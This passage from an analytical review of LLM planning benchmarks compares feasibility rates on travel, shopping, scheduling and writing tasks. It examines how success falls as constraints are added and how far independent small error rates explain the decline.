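The largest group of errors, 101 in travel and 52 in shopping, were failures to make the whole plan fit together. In travel, activities overlapped, or one day ended in a different place from where the next began. In shopping, the model picked products that each matched the request but missed the combination of products and coupons with the lowest total price. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents lack a reliable way to check the whole plan and revise earlier choices.

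These counts are rough. A travel run can contain several errors, so there are more errors than runs, and the 101 errors do not mean that every plan failed in this way. The largest group, global failures, includes both visiting two restaurants of the same type, which breaks a rule about variety, and failing to fit lunch between two timed visits, which is a much less simple mistake. In shopping, some baskets that the annotators labelled as failures may have been feasible but not the cheapest. All 140 runs come from one model. Its successor fails commonsense checks much less often, and the mix of errors it still makes may be different.

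### TREK: one good model and a long tail

In *TREK*, 15 models planned trips with the same agent program. The database holds 212,530 records of flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars in 375 cities. The cities and airports are real, but everything a traveller can book is computer-generated. Each model attempted every task once and could make up to 15 searches per task, compared with DeepPlanning's limit of 400 calls.

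GPT-5.6 produced a feasible plan for 46.2% of the 533 solvable tasks, with a 95% interval from 41.9% to 50.4%. The next two models were Kimi-K2.5 with 17.1% and GLM-5 with 13.1%. The median was 6.6%, and Amazon's Nova-Pro solved none of the tasks. No Claude models were tested because their provider blocks access from where the researchers ran the tests. The 29-point gap behind GPT-5.6 may therefore reflect the choice of models as much as the difficulty of the tasks.

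The score for each dimension shows which constraints the models missed. The table gives the share of plans that failed each constraint, counting only the tasks where that constraint applies.

| Constraint | GPT-5.6 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs that follow from who is travelling | 53.7% | 77.3% | 74.9% | 91.2% |
| Enough time to reach each stop | 13.3% | 85.4% | 68.5% | 93.8% |
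| Everything the request names or requires | 12.8% | 15.0% | 42.6% | 59.7% |
| All the cities, on trips to several | 9.6% | 6.7% | 18.8% | 47.2% |
| Opening hours | 5.4% | 10.1% | 30.0% | 64.0% |
| Budget | 5.3% | 8.6% | 16.3% | 56.7% |
| Only places and services in the database | 5.1% | 5.4% | 13.1% | 40.0% |
| The right city, on trips to one | 0.4% | 2.0% | 3.6% | 25.1% |

GPT-5.6 most often misses the needs that follow from who is travelling, and it fails these four times as often as any other kind of constraint. Qwen3-Next-80B fails nearly every constraint on a large share of tasks, and only 0.4% of its plans are feasible.

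A model can do well on most constraints and still rarely produce a feasible plan because it handles one badly. DeepSeek-V3.2 sticks to the database about as well as GPT-5.6, leaves out cities less often, and keeps to the budget on more than 90% of tasks. But 85.4% of its plans don't leave enough time to get from one stop to the next, and its feasibility rate is 4.9%.

Models sometimes break the database rule by using knowledge that would be correct elsewhere. When planning a trip to Istanbul and Thessaloniki, Nova-Pro booked hotels from the database and then scheduled a visit to the Hagia Sophia. The plan failed because the Hagia Sophia, though a real building in Istanbul, is not in the invented database. This is a fair test of following instructions, since models are told to use only what the tools return, but a real traveller could have made the visit.

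### How unstated are the unstated needs?

In *TREK*, the needs of a particular kind of traveller are among the two constraints that each of the 15 models misses most often, with failure rates from 53.7% to 91.2%.

The request names the type of traveller, such as "elderly travelers" or "with pets", and the model has to work out which facilities that traveller needs and book places that offer them. The instructions are explicit that the description is a requirement and that the search tools can filter by amenity, so ignoring it can't be put down to an unclear task.

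The program checks each combination of traveller type, kind of booking and city. If an elderly couple visits two cities, the hotel, the attractions and the rental car each need a suitable facility in both. That makes six checks, and the plan fails if it misses any of them. Each check is quite lenient, though, because one facility from the list is usually enough. The facilities that *TREK* associates with disabled travellers include ramps, grab rails and visual fire alarms, so a hotel with the alarms but no ramp could pass even if the traveller uses a wheelchair.

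In other cases the check may be too strict. It requires a luxury traveller's hotel to have five stars and a spa, a gym, premium bedding or a bar, but a traveller might be happy in a five-star hotel with none of these. *TREK* acknowledges that surveys support the existence of each type of traveller but not the exact list of facilities, which the researchers chose because a program can check it. They have not yet asked people to rate the models' plans. The 53.7% is good evidence that GPT-5.6 often overlooks the facilities on the list, but the share of travellers its plans would disappoint could be higher or lower.

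Only 86.3% of GPT-5.6's plans passed both timing checks (opening hours and time to reach each stop), so its feasibility rate could not have been higher than that even if every hotel had met these needs.

### Forty-five minutes to go next door

The time needed to reach each stop separates the models more than any other constraint, with failure rates from 13.3% to 93.8%. For distances below about 180 kilometres, where travelling by road is faster than flying, *TREK* uses this rule:

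minimum minutes between two stops = the larger of 45 and (15 + distance in kilometres)

A plan must allow 75 minutes between two sights 60 kilometres apart, which is reasonable, but it must also allow 45 minutes between two sights on the same square, which is too long. A plan that allows half an hour between them fails, so some of the failures are plans that a traveller could easily have followed.

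The models could have avoided all of them, because a free tool returns the exact minimum travel time between any two places. On average they used it in 54.6% of their attempts. Qwen3-Next-80B used it in 95.6% and still had the highest failure rate. Looking up the travel time is not enough, because the model also has to move later visits when the trip takes longer than expected, and those visits have their own opening hours.

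### Budgets without a price list

GPT-5.6 rarely overspends in *TREK*, although half of the solvable tasks have a budget only 2% to 10% above the cost of the cheapest valid plan. Models did much worse at keeping to the budget in *TravelEval* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), published a month earlier. It tested seven models on 1,150 requests for trips in ten Chinese cities, and each kept to the budget in fewer than 40% of its plans. The rate was 38.3% for GPT-4o when it answered directly and 31.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model overall.

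The main difference is probably that these models had no search tools. A model that cannot look up room prices has to estimate them, and a few low guesses can push the real cost of the trip over the limit. Chen and colleagues blame both the lack of tools and weak arithmetic. They also tested Claude Code, an agent that can use tools, and it kept to the budget in 57.0% of its plans overall and 28.0% on the hard requests, which include the tightest budgets. The comparison is only suggestive, because the agent ran on a newer Claude model and the researchers describe the result as preliminary.

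Two ordinary programs did better without any language model. One prioritises an enjoyable trip and is allowed to exceed the budget moderately, but it still stayed within the limit 62.7% of the time. The other prioritises the budget and opening hours and reached 92.2%. It is unclear why it missed the rest, but some budgets may have been too low for any plan it could build. The first program scored higher on the traveller's experience, so there was a trade-off between experience and staying within budget.

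TravelEval also shows that models invent more places when they have more preferences to satisfy. In one group of tests, Chen and colleagues kept the basic trip the same and added preferences in two steps. The share of attractions that were not in the database rose from 1.3% to 4.0% for GPT-5. For GPT-4o mini with ReAct, a prompting method that alternates reasoning and actions, it rose from 2.0% to 17.9% and then fell to 10.4%. An invented attraction can match any preference, so including one may make a plan seem to meet more of the traveller's wishes.

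### Why the best scores run from 33% to 98%

The scores in the table at the start of this section come from different models, so comparing the benchmarks requires models tested on more than one. GPT-5.2 scored 32.7% on *WorldTravel*, 35.0% on DeepPlanning's travel tasks and 61.4% on its shopping tasks, so the choice of tasks can nearly double a single model's score.

Five other models took both DeepPlanning's travel tasks and *TREK*. The DeepPlanning scores are with thinking on.

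| Model | DeepPlanning, travel | *TREK* |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.4% | 17.1% |
| GLM-5 | 0.4% | 13.1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.4% | 11.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.7% | 4.9% |

All five models scored higher on *TREK* than on DeepPlanning, so *TREK* is the easier benchmark for them. Its best published score is still 15 points lower than DeepPlanning's because the top scores come from different models, with Claude Opus 4.6 tested on one benchmark and GPT-5.6 on the other.

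The length of the plans is a likely reason. A DeepPlanning itinerary has to account for the whole day, including meals and every transfer. *TREK* has no restaurant bookings and requires only one attraction visit in each city where the traveller spends the night, so its plans have fewer places where the timing can go wrong. In the earlier example of the museum and the tower, lunch made the museum-first plan impossible.

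Having to search for information also lowers scores, but a model that has all the facts can still fail to combine them. GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.6% on TravelPlanner when it had to search, and only 4.4% when it received all the information with the request. In the 30-task *WorldTravel* experiment, giving GPT-5.2 a ready-made list of times and opening hours did not raise its score.

*BANGLAPLAN* avoids several of these difficulties because its problems contain the facts and state the objective. The model does not have to infer what a family or a business traveller would want, which is where GPT-5.6 loses most of its points in *TREK*.

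Strict scoring explains some of the low travel scores, but not GPT-6.1 Sol's high score on *BANGLAPLAN*. The model got 98.4% of the solvable problems right under an exact-match rule that is stricter than the travel checks in DeepPlanning and *TREK*. It is also newer than any model in the travel rankings, so the gap between 46% and 98% reflects both a better model and easier problems. The published results cannot separate these two effects because neither DeepPlanning nor *TREK* has a score for GPT-6.1 Sol.

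## How fast does the feasibility rate fall as constraints are added?

GPT-5.2's score of 32.7% on *WorldTravel* is an average over tasks with very different numbers of constraints. More than 40% of its itineraries were feasible on tasks with up to nine hard constraints, but only 13.5% were feasible on tasks with ten or eleven. *WorldTravel* concludes that current models reach a limit at about ten constraints. Other tests also show a fall, but at different numbers of constraints.

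### The 150 itineraries of WorldTravel

The tasks are to plan trips in Berlin, Vienna, Rome, Barcelona and Florence. The model can make up to 30 calls to tools that return booking pages, visitor guides, menus and travel times. The tools return written descriptions in the text-only setting and screenshots in the other, where the model has to recognize, for example, that a greyed-out time slot is unavailable.

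Each task has 6 to 13 hard constraints, all about time. Soft constraints bring the total to between 10 and 23. Many attractions and restaurants admit visitors only at set times. A task can include up to five of these fixed-time bookings, and more than 80% of tasks have at least two.

| Model | Feasible, text only | Feasible, screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7% | 19.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.3% | 14.0% |
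| GPT-5.1 | 16.7% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.7% | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 14.0% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0% | 2.7% |
| Doubao-1.8-Pro | 8.7% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.0% | 1.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 8.0% | not tested |
| Qwen-3-A235B | 2.7% | not tested |

Five people with graduate-level education also planned a sample of 30 tasks, and 77.86% of their itineraries were feasible. They broke 6.5% of the hard constraints, while GPT-5.2 broke 21.9% in the text-only setting. The human results are not broken down by number of constraints, so it is unclear whether people also do worse on tasks with more constraints.

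Almost all of GPT-5.2's infeasible text-only itineraries failed the constraints on entry times and opening hours. Only 51 of its 150 itineraries met these constraints, and 49 of those were feasible overall. GPT-5.1 did slightly better on entry times, with 53 itineraries, but it allowed enough time for early arrival in only 57, compared with 113 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 produced more feasible plans because it left enough time before and during visits, not because it chose better entry times.

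### From 36% to 3%

*WorldTravel* groups the text-only results by the number of hard constraints in the task:

| Hard constraints | Average of the models | GPT-5.2 | GLM-4.6 | Qwen-3-A235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–7 | 36.3% | over 40% | 28.1% | 9.4% |
| 8–9 | 18.3% | over 40% | at most 12% | at most 4% |
| 10–11 | 3.4% | 13.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 or more | 3.1% | not published | not published | not published |

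The two "at most" figures follow from the group sizes. The appendix uses different groups, with 57 tasks at 6 to 8 hard constraints, 38 at 9 or 10, and 55 at 11 to 13. In the 6–7 group, GLM-4.6's 28.1% and Qwen's 9.4% are consistent with nine and three tasks solved out of 32. That would leave 25 tasks with exactly eight constraints, so the 8–9 group has at least 25 tasks. GLM-4.6 produced 12 feasible itineraries in the whole benchmark, including nine in the 6–7 group and none with 10 or 11 constraints. It therefore solved at most three tasks in the 8–9 group, or 12%.

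GPT-5.2's rate of 13.5% is most likely 5 of 37 tasks, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain a drop from over 40%. The last two averages, 3.4% and 3.1%, are practically the same because the rate is already close to zero.

### Is ten constraints a limit?

The average success rate across models falls most steeply in relative terms at about ten constraints, but individual models break down at different points. GLM-4.6 had lost more than half of its success rate by eight or nine constraints, when GPT-5.2 was still above 40%. GPT-5.2's large drop came at ten or eleven.

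The number also depends on what counts as a constraint. If soft constraints count, every task in the benchmark has at least ten, even the tasks that GPT-5.2 often solved. For TravelPlanner, *WorldTravel* counts about three constraints per task and *HiMAP-Travel* counts an average of four, while TravelPlanner's own program has 13 checks. A limit of ten in one benchmark therefore can't be applied to another, or to a traveller's own list of wishes.

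A bigger problem is that the researchers wrote 150 tasks and sorted them afterwards, rather than adding constraints to the same task one at a time, so the groups differ in other ways. The checking program has three tests for a stop: whether the visit starts at a permitted time, whether it lasts long enough, and whether the traveller arrives early enough. If all three apply to every stop, a task with six hard constraints has two stops and one with twelve has four. Each extra stop also adds a journey and more pages to look up, so the number of hard constraints may largely measure the plan's length.

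The larger tasks may also have fewer solutions. If the designers blocked alternative time slots more thoroughly in the long itineraries, part of the fall in feasibility comes from the missing alternatives rather than the number of constraints.

Each group also contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. The designers turned each core scenario into several tasks by changing details such as the travellers' ages, the group size or the ticket type. A group of 37 tasks could therefore come from only a few scenarios, and one scenario with an especially awkward schedule could produce a run of failures that looks like a threshold.

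*WorldTravel* measures how tightly a task is coupled by its number of fixed-time bookings, but the 30 most tightly coupled tasks were no harder than average. GPT-5.2 solved 11 of them, or 36.7%, which is slightly more than its overall rate. The five models with published results on these tasks averaged 18.0%, compared with 17.3% on the whole benchmark. The average for tasks with ten or more hard constraints is only about 3%, so most of the 30 tasks probably have fewer than ten. The number of fixed bookings and the number of hard constraints are probably fairly separate properties, and the feasibility rate falls only as the number of hard constraints rises.

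Models from late 2025 rarely managed the larger itineraries in this benchmark, but the results don't establish that ten is the point where planning breaks down.

### BANGLAPLAN: more than twenty constraints and facts

BANGLAPLAN, from October 2026, includes much newer models. Masud and colleagues set its problems in Bangladesh, in ten families including clinic appointments, ferry journeys, garment-factory shifts and the distribution of relief rice. They graded each problem's difficulty by counting its binding constraints and the supporting facts needed to solve it. Easy problems have up to 10 of these, medium ones 11 to 20, and hard ones more than 20. They fixed these boundaries before testing any model.

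In one of the simpler problems, a student has to print her admit card before an exam. The shop opens at 8:00, printing takes 10 minutes, the journey takes 25 minutes and the gate closes at 8:45. She can arrive at 8:35, so a feasible plan exists, but there would be none if the gate closed at 8:30.

The table shows how often each model gave the correct plan for a solvable problem. The percentages that Masud and colleagues report are consistent with 250 easy and 297 hard solvable problems, which leaves 197 medium ones. The medium rates for the first two models are calculated from these counts and the models' overall scores.

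| Model | Easy (up to 10 items) | Medium (11–20) | Hard (over 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 96.0% | 86.3% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, thinking | 91.6% | 84.3% | 59.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | not published | not published | at least 96.0% |

GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.5-27B both lose accuracy at each step, and they lose more at the second step than at the first. With thinking off, Qwen3.5-27B starts much lower, at 37.2%, and ends at 7.4%.

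GPT-6.1 Sol made only 12 errors on the 744 solvable problems. Even if all 12 were on hard problems, it solved 285 of 297:

lowest possible rate on hard problems = (297 − 12) ÷ 297 = 96.0%

GPT-6.1 Sol's lowest possible accuracy on the hard problems is about the same as GPT-6 Luna's accuracy on the easy ones. From easy to hard, GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy can fall by at most 4 percentage points, while GPT-6 Luna's falls by 27. Four of GPT-6.1 Sol's 12 errors were feasible plans, so its lowest possible feasibility rate is slightly higher than its lowest possible accuracy, at 97.3%.

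Masud and colleagues ran both GPT models at low reasoning effort, so a difference in that setting does not explain the gap. However, Luna and Sol may also differ in size, which may explain as much of the gap as the newer version does.

### Why the two results are hard to compare

BANGLAPLAN states every fact in the problem, but in *WorldTravel* the model has to find opening hours, visit lengths and travel times on separate pages, and the number of facts to find grows with the number of stops. A model that overlooks a page cannot meet the constraint described there. Overlooked facts are probably not the whole explanation, since giving GPT-5.2 a list of the facts did not help.

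The two benchmarks also count different things. An "item" in BANGLAPLAN can be a fact, such as the length of a journey, that would be only part of a constraint in *WorldTravel*. A problem with more than 20 items may therefore have far fewer than 20 hard constraints by *WorldTravel*'s definition. Masud and colleagues also did not check whether people find the hard problems harder.

BANGLAPLAN does not separate the effect of more constraints from the effect of longer answers either. The small model Qwen3.5-2B broke the required format on 14.0% of easy problems and 32.0% of hard ones, which Masud and colleagues attribute to longer answers. The type of answer matters too. GPT-6 Luna was right on 98.0% of the problems that only required choosing a category, but on 76.2% of those that required a schedule. If schedules are more common among the hard problems, they account for part of the fall in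 GPT-6 Luna's accuracy. GPT-6.1 Sol had little difficulty with schedules and got 97.9% of them right.

No model was tested on both BANGLAPLAN and *WorldTravel*. GPT-6.1 Sol may well do much better than GPT-5.2 on the long itineraries in *WorldTravel*, but we can't tell how much better from its BANGLAPLAN score.

### Longer trips and more complicated shopping

DeepPlanning, by Zhang and colleagues, varies the size of the task more directly by comparing trips of two to seven days. Claude Opus 4.5, GLM-4.7 and Grok 4.1 Fast all scored lower as the trips got longer.

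This comparison uses composite scores, which give partial credit. GLM-4.7 and Grok 4.1 Fast had feasibility rates of 0.4% and 2.7% on the travel tasks, so those rates could hardly have fallen further. The composite scores show that the longer plans also met fewer of the requirements, rather than just failing more often because of a single error.

The commonsense rules stay the same however long the trip is, but a longer plan has more places to break them. A rule against overlapping activities, for example, applies to perhaps a dozen activities on a two-day trip and to several times as many on a seven-day one. The longer trip therefore has no more constraints of this kind if we count rules, but several times as many if we count each activity a rule applies to.

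The shopping tasks come in three levels, each adding a kind of constraint that links the products in the basket. Level 2 adds requirements such as price ranges, and level 3 adds coupons that depend on timing. Case accuracy fell from level 1 to level 3 for the same three models. Comparing these levels comes closer to testing the effect of added constraints than comparing trips of different lengths does, but the levels still consist of different tasks.

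### Adding constraints to the same kind of problem

A cleaner test would take one planning problem, add constraints to it and leave everything else alone. Several studies come close.

*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) adds simple one-line constraints to planning problems. Performance dropped in every case and often halved. Halving is about as large a relative drop as the one between the 6–7 and 8–9 groups in *WorldTravel*, but it happened without a long list of requirements.

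*LexiCon* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) uses a program that takes a problem an ordinary planning program can solve, adds 1, 3, 5, 7 or 10 constraints, and checks that a solution still exists. In one example, an agent has to reach a red ball in a set of connected rooms, which takes four actions without constraints. The added constraints are that the agent must never unlock the green door, must visit the first room at some point, and must make sure that a purple box is in another room at that time or later. With these constraints, the shortest plan takes 14 actions.

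OpenAI's reasoning model o3 took these tests in five settings. One was Blocksworld, a classic puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks:

| Constraints added | Shortest plan found by o3 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 76% |
| 3 | 30% |
| 5 | 26% |
| 7 | 10% |
| 10 | 0% |

The rate falls most between one and three constraints. Each rate is based on only 30 problems, so the small difference between three and five means little. The scoring is also stricter than a test of feasibility, because a valid plan with one unnecessary action fails. But with ten constraints, most of the models usually failed to produce any valid plan, even one with unnecessary actions. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

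The added constraints make the plans longer here too, in this case by design, because the program keeps only constraints that rule out the original shortest plan and force a detour. The results therefore cover only constraints that change the answer. Real requests also contain constraints that don't change it, such as a generous budget, and those should lower the feasibility rate less.

In *R-ConstraintBench*, Jain and Wetter (2025) tested the effect of the number of constraints separately from the effect of their type. Models had to schedule the jobs in a project, such as moving a data centre. Jain and Wetter first added more and more rules that one job must finish before another starts, and strong models remained close to a perfect score. They then added periods when equipment is unavailable, time windows for jobs, and pairs of jobs that cannot run at the same time. The feasibility rate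 collapsed when these types of constraint interacted by restricting the same hours.

Adding constraints does not always make models' plans worse. When Chen and colleagues raised the number of preferences and tightened the budget in steps in TravelEval, models did adequately at the low and high levels but badly at the medium one. They attribute this to weak reasoning about trade-offs between several preferences and a moderate budget. Another possibility is that a very tight budget makes some decisions easier, since a traveller who can afford only the cheapest hotel has no choice of hotel.

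### When the constraints appear one by one

People often mention a requirement only after they see a plan that ignores it. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation with 307 household tasks, such as removing the wrinkles from a suit. Each task has two kinds of hidden constraints. World constraints concern what is available (there is no iron at home), and user constraints concern what the person will accept (no tools that produce high heat). The model proposes a plan, receives feedback on which constraints it broke, and tries again. If a plan breaks both kinds, the feedback covers the world constraints first.

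AdaPlanBench is one of the few tests that increase the number of constraints while keeping the tasks the same. Each of its 307 tasks comes with three sets of constraints, which contain about 21, 41 and 80 constraints on average. Both accuracy and the share of plans that break no constraint fell as the sets grew.

At the middle level, however, GPT-5 ended 89.6% of the tasks with a plan that broke none of about 41 constraints. It learned of roughly 4.5 constraints per turn over about six turns, so it probably had to handle more than half of the 41. This is strong evidence against a general limit of ten constraints. The rate stayed high because most of these constraints only forbid a tool or a method. A plan that uses a damp towel can satisfy both a ban on irons and a dislike of high heat, whereas an extra museum visit uses hours that other visits need.

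GPT-5's accuracy was lower, at 67.75%, because a plan also has to work. Three language models rate each plan on eight qualities, including safety and whether it would achieve the goal, and the plan fails if its average rating on any of them is below 4 out of 5. Models can often meet all the constraints without achieving the goal. Gemini 3.1 Pro met all the constraints in 91.2% of the tasks, but its accuracy was only 34.5%.

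The feasibility rate falls partly because of how Liu and colleagues chose the constraints. They asked three models to propose plans, turned the tools in those plans into constraints, and repeated the process with the new constraints in force. Each round blocks the solutions that a model would be likely to propose next. By the third round, the model needs a more unusual idea and has more things to avoid.

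Forgetting earlier constraints is a smaller part of the problem. When the researchers repeated all the revealed constraints at every turn, the share of plans that broke no constraint typically rose by 5 to 15 percentage points, but accuracy rose by less than 3 points for three of the four models tested. Difficulty also depends on the type of constraint, which a simple count hides. User constraints hurt performance more than world constraints, perhaps because a single preference can rule out many tools.

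Some of the measured fall may come from the scoring. A language model, GPT-5.4, checks which constraints a plan has broken, and its results exactly matched the majority of human annotators in 89.8% of 166 checked turns. It has more chances to wrongly mark a constraint as broken when there are 80 constraints than when there are 21. Liu and colleagues also found that plans scored lower in later turns, but only tasks that the model being tested could not finish sooner reach those turns, so the comparison is partly between easier and harder tasks.

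### What has changed with newer models

The feasibility rate generally falls as constraints are added across block puzzles, itineraries, shopping and household tasks, and for models from o3 to GPT-6 Luna. The main exception is the middle level of TravelEval. The rate also falls when the underlying tasks stay the same, so longer or less familiar tasks cannot be the only reason.

Models start to fail at different problem sizes. In *WorldTravel*, GLM-4.6 failed most tasks with eight or nine hard constraints, while GPT-5.2 still often solved tasks of that size. In BANGLAPLAN, GPT-6 Luna's accuracy fell by more than a quarter from the easy problems to the hard ones, while GPT-6.1 Sol's fell by almost nothing. The planning system around the model also matters. On TravelPlanner requests with five or more constraints, *HiMAP-Travel* reports a pass rate of 2.1% for a single agent using ReAct and 36.8%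 for its own team of agents.

GPT-6.1 Sol's feasibility rate might well fall on problems with 50 or 100 interacting constraints, even though its results on BANGLAPLAN are nearly flat. It gets almost everything right, so the problems may be too easy to reveal a decline, and the benchmark puts all problems with more than 20 items in one group, which would hide any decline within that range. GPT-6 Luna would have looked almost as steady in a test that ended at ten items. The ten-constraint limit is best read as describing how models from late 2025 handled timed city itineraries. With newer models, the fall will probably begin later, at a point these tests have not located.

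## How much of the fall comes from multiplying small error rates?

Part of the fall would happen even if extra constraints made nothing harder. Suppose a model meets each constraint with probability p, and its success on one constraint tells us nothing about its success on another. The failures are then independent, and the chance of meeting all k constraints is:

feasibility rate = p × p × … × p = pᵏ

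| Rate for each constraint | 5 constraints | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 21% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 46% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 86% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.0% |

If a model meets each constraint 95% of the time, more than half of its plans with 15 constraints would fail. For 90% of those plans to be feasible, it would have to meet each constraint 99.3% of the time (0.90^(1/15) = 0.993), which means breaking each one only about once in 143 plans.

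Multiplying pass rates sometimes predicts feasibility well. On TravelPlanner, 15.2% of GPT-4-Turbo's plans met all the commonsense constraints and 23.1% met all the hard ones. If the two outcomes were independent, 0.152 × 0.231 = 3.5% of plans would be feasible, and 4.4% were. With 1,000 requests, a difference that small could be chance.

### Limits that hold without independence

Even when failures are related, the single rates put limits on the feasibility rate:

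highest possible rate = the lowest single rate

lowest possible rate = 1 − the sum of the failure rates (or 0, if that is negative)

Of plans A, B and C for the day with the museum and the tower, one failed on lunch and a different one failed on the budget. That leaves one feasible plan in three, the lowest rate possible when each constraint fails in a third of the plans (1 − 1/3 − 1/3). The highest possible rate is two in three, which would occur if both failures were in the same plan. If the failures were independent, the expected rate would be 2/3 × 2/3, or about 44%.

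*When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tests models on growing lists of instructions. In its results, GPT-4o followed three of six coding-style rules every time, and the other three 99.2%, 86.8% and 79.4% of the time. If those rates stayed the same with all six rules in force, between 65.4% and 79.4% of its programs would follow every rule, depending on how often the failures occurred in the same program. Multiplying the rates, which assumes the failures are independent, gives 68.4%.

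The range of possible feasibility rates narrows as a model becomes more reliable on each constraint. If a model satisfies each of 15 constraints 95% of the time, its feasibility rate could be from 25% to 95%. At 99.3% for each constraint, the rate must be between 89.5% and 99.3%, so it hardly matters whether the failures are independent.

Benchmarks often publish only the average of the single-constraint rates. If the rates differ, raising that average to the power k, where k is the number of constraints, overestimates their product. For two constraints with rates m + d and m − d, the product is m² − d², which is less than m². The six coding rules average 94.2%, and raising that to the sixth power gives about 70%, slightly more than the true product of 68.4%.

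The error from multiplying rates can be much larger. The simple search program that Xie and colleagues tested met 72.0% of the commonsense constraints. If it had met each of the eight constraints independently at that rate, about 72 plans in 1,000 (0.72⁸) would have met them all, but none did. A single constraint that the program never met could explain this.

### Essays with up to twelve constraints

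Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested how single rates and joint rates change together. The tasks are short pieces of writing rather than plans, but a program can check every constraint exactly, and the number of constraints can rise from 1 to 12 while the pool of 36 constraint types stays the same. One prompt asks for an essay on renewable energy without the letter "e", in exactly three paragraphs, with no word longer than eight letters, and including the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

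Fifteen models answered the prompts. The results come from 314,108 checks, which exclude a set of deliberately impossible prompts. The program that writes the prompts picks constraint types at random, shuffles their order and rejects combinations that clash. It rejects about 32% of combinations of four constraints and 98% of combinations of twelve.

Two formulas summarize the results:

rate for each constraint = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

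rate for all constraints at once = e^(−0.376k) + 0.003

Vasileva fitted the first formula to prompts with up to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. The last column of the table shows the results expected if constraints were met independently and the same fitted rate applied to every model and constraint.

| Constraints | Each constraint (fitted) | All at once (fitted) | Product of the single rates |
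|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 69% | 72% |
| 4 | 56% | 23% | 10% |
| 8 | 41% | 5% | 0.08% |
| 12 | 29% | 1.4% | under 0.0001% |

Each added constraint cut the pass rate of structural constraints, such as an exact number of sentences, by about 7.3% of the rate they had alone. Lexical constraints, such as a forbidden word, lost 3.6%. Vasileva attributes the difference to tracking, because a model can include a required word once and move on but has to keep counting sentences until the end. Partial-credit scores support this. Answers to the constraint that no word may appear twice earned 78.6% of the available credit on average, but only 28.4% passed. Constraints with a larger gap between average credit and pass rate tended to decline faster, with a correlation of −0.58.

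Avoiding a letter and never repeating a two-word sequence are clear exceptions. Both require tracking throughout the answer, yet with eight or more constraints, models satisfied them 95% and 86% as often as when each was the only constraint. Tracking therefore explains only part of the fall. It could still matter for travel plans, where the model must keep a running total to stay within a spending limit and each visit changes the time left for the next.

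### Nearly independent?

Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent, so the rate of satisfying all the constraints together is roughly the product of the rates for each one. The evidence is φ, the correlation between failures on two constraints, which is 0 when the failures are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. Across 601 pairs of constraint types, the mean φ was 0.067, and 54% of the pairs were within 0.05 of zero. The few strong correlations, of about 0.5, arose because one mistake can break several constraints. For example, a model that writes the wrong number of sentences fails every constraint that depends on that number.

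Multiplying the rates for individual constraints gives a poor estimate of how often answers meet all of them. At eight constraints, models met 40.7% of the individual constraints. If each constraint were met independently at that rate, 0.08% of answers (0.407⁸) would meet all eight. The actual share was 5.7%, about 75 times as high.

One reason is that the 40.7% combines results from strong and weak models. Suppose one model meets 90% of constraints and another meets 50%. Their average is 70%, and 0.7⁸ is 5.8%. But the first model meets all eight constraints 43.0% of the time and the second 0.4%, an average of 21.7%. Averaging the single-constraint rates first hides the fact that the strong model produces nearly all the successes.

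A mix of easy and hard tasks has the same effect if the constraints within each task tend to be easy or hard together. Combining easy and hard constraint types at random does not have this effect, because a hard type is then as likely to appear with easy ones as with other hard ones.

Vasileva's table of single rates for each model shows how much mixing models contributes. Raising each model's own rate to the eighth power and averaging gives 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 accounts for three quarters of that. This is much closer to the observed rate than 0.08% is, but the observed rate is still almost four times as high. The remaining successes must occur because each model's failures cluster in some answers and leave others free of errors.

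Even a small mean correlation of 0.067 matters here because eight constraints form 28 pairs. In the beta-binomial model, a standard description of clustered successes, a correlation of that size raises the expected rate from 1.5% to 2.7%. About half of the observed rate remains unexplained.

Some models probably have much more clustering than the typical one. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the solvable prompts they failed, and a refusal misses most of the constraints at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro put its answer in the required tags only 47% of the time. When the tags were missing, the program scored the whole response, including any reasoning in it. Because Vasileva takes the median φ across models for each pair, clustering that affects only a few models has little effect on the average.

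Vasileva also compares the joint rate with the rate predicted if constraints were independent, but the baseline seems to be the wrong one. The two rates differ by 26 points at one constraint, where the gap should be zero because there is nothing to multiply. The prediction there is about 44%, close to the 42.8% that models scored on all constraints in prompts of every size. The baseline therefore seems to use rates for individual constraints, averaged over prompts with 1 to 12 constraints, which are too low for short lists and too high for long ones.

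The gap shrinks to 1 point at twelve constraints, but the observed 1.4% is still more than three times the prediction of about 0.4%. Any two rates that approach zero end up close together, so the smaller gap is not good evidence for Vasileva's view that failures become independent under a heavy load.

### Errors that appear only in company

Whether a model fails constraints independently is also a separate question from why its rate of meeting each one falls as more are added. GPT-5.5 met 98.4% of constraints given alone. If it had kept that rate with seven constraints at once, and its failures were independent, it would have met all seven 89% of the time. It actually met all seven less than 50% of the time. Compounding its small single-constraint error rate therefore explains about 9 percentage points of a fall of at least 48.

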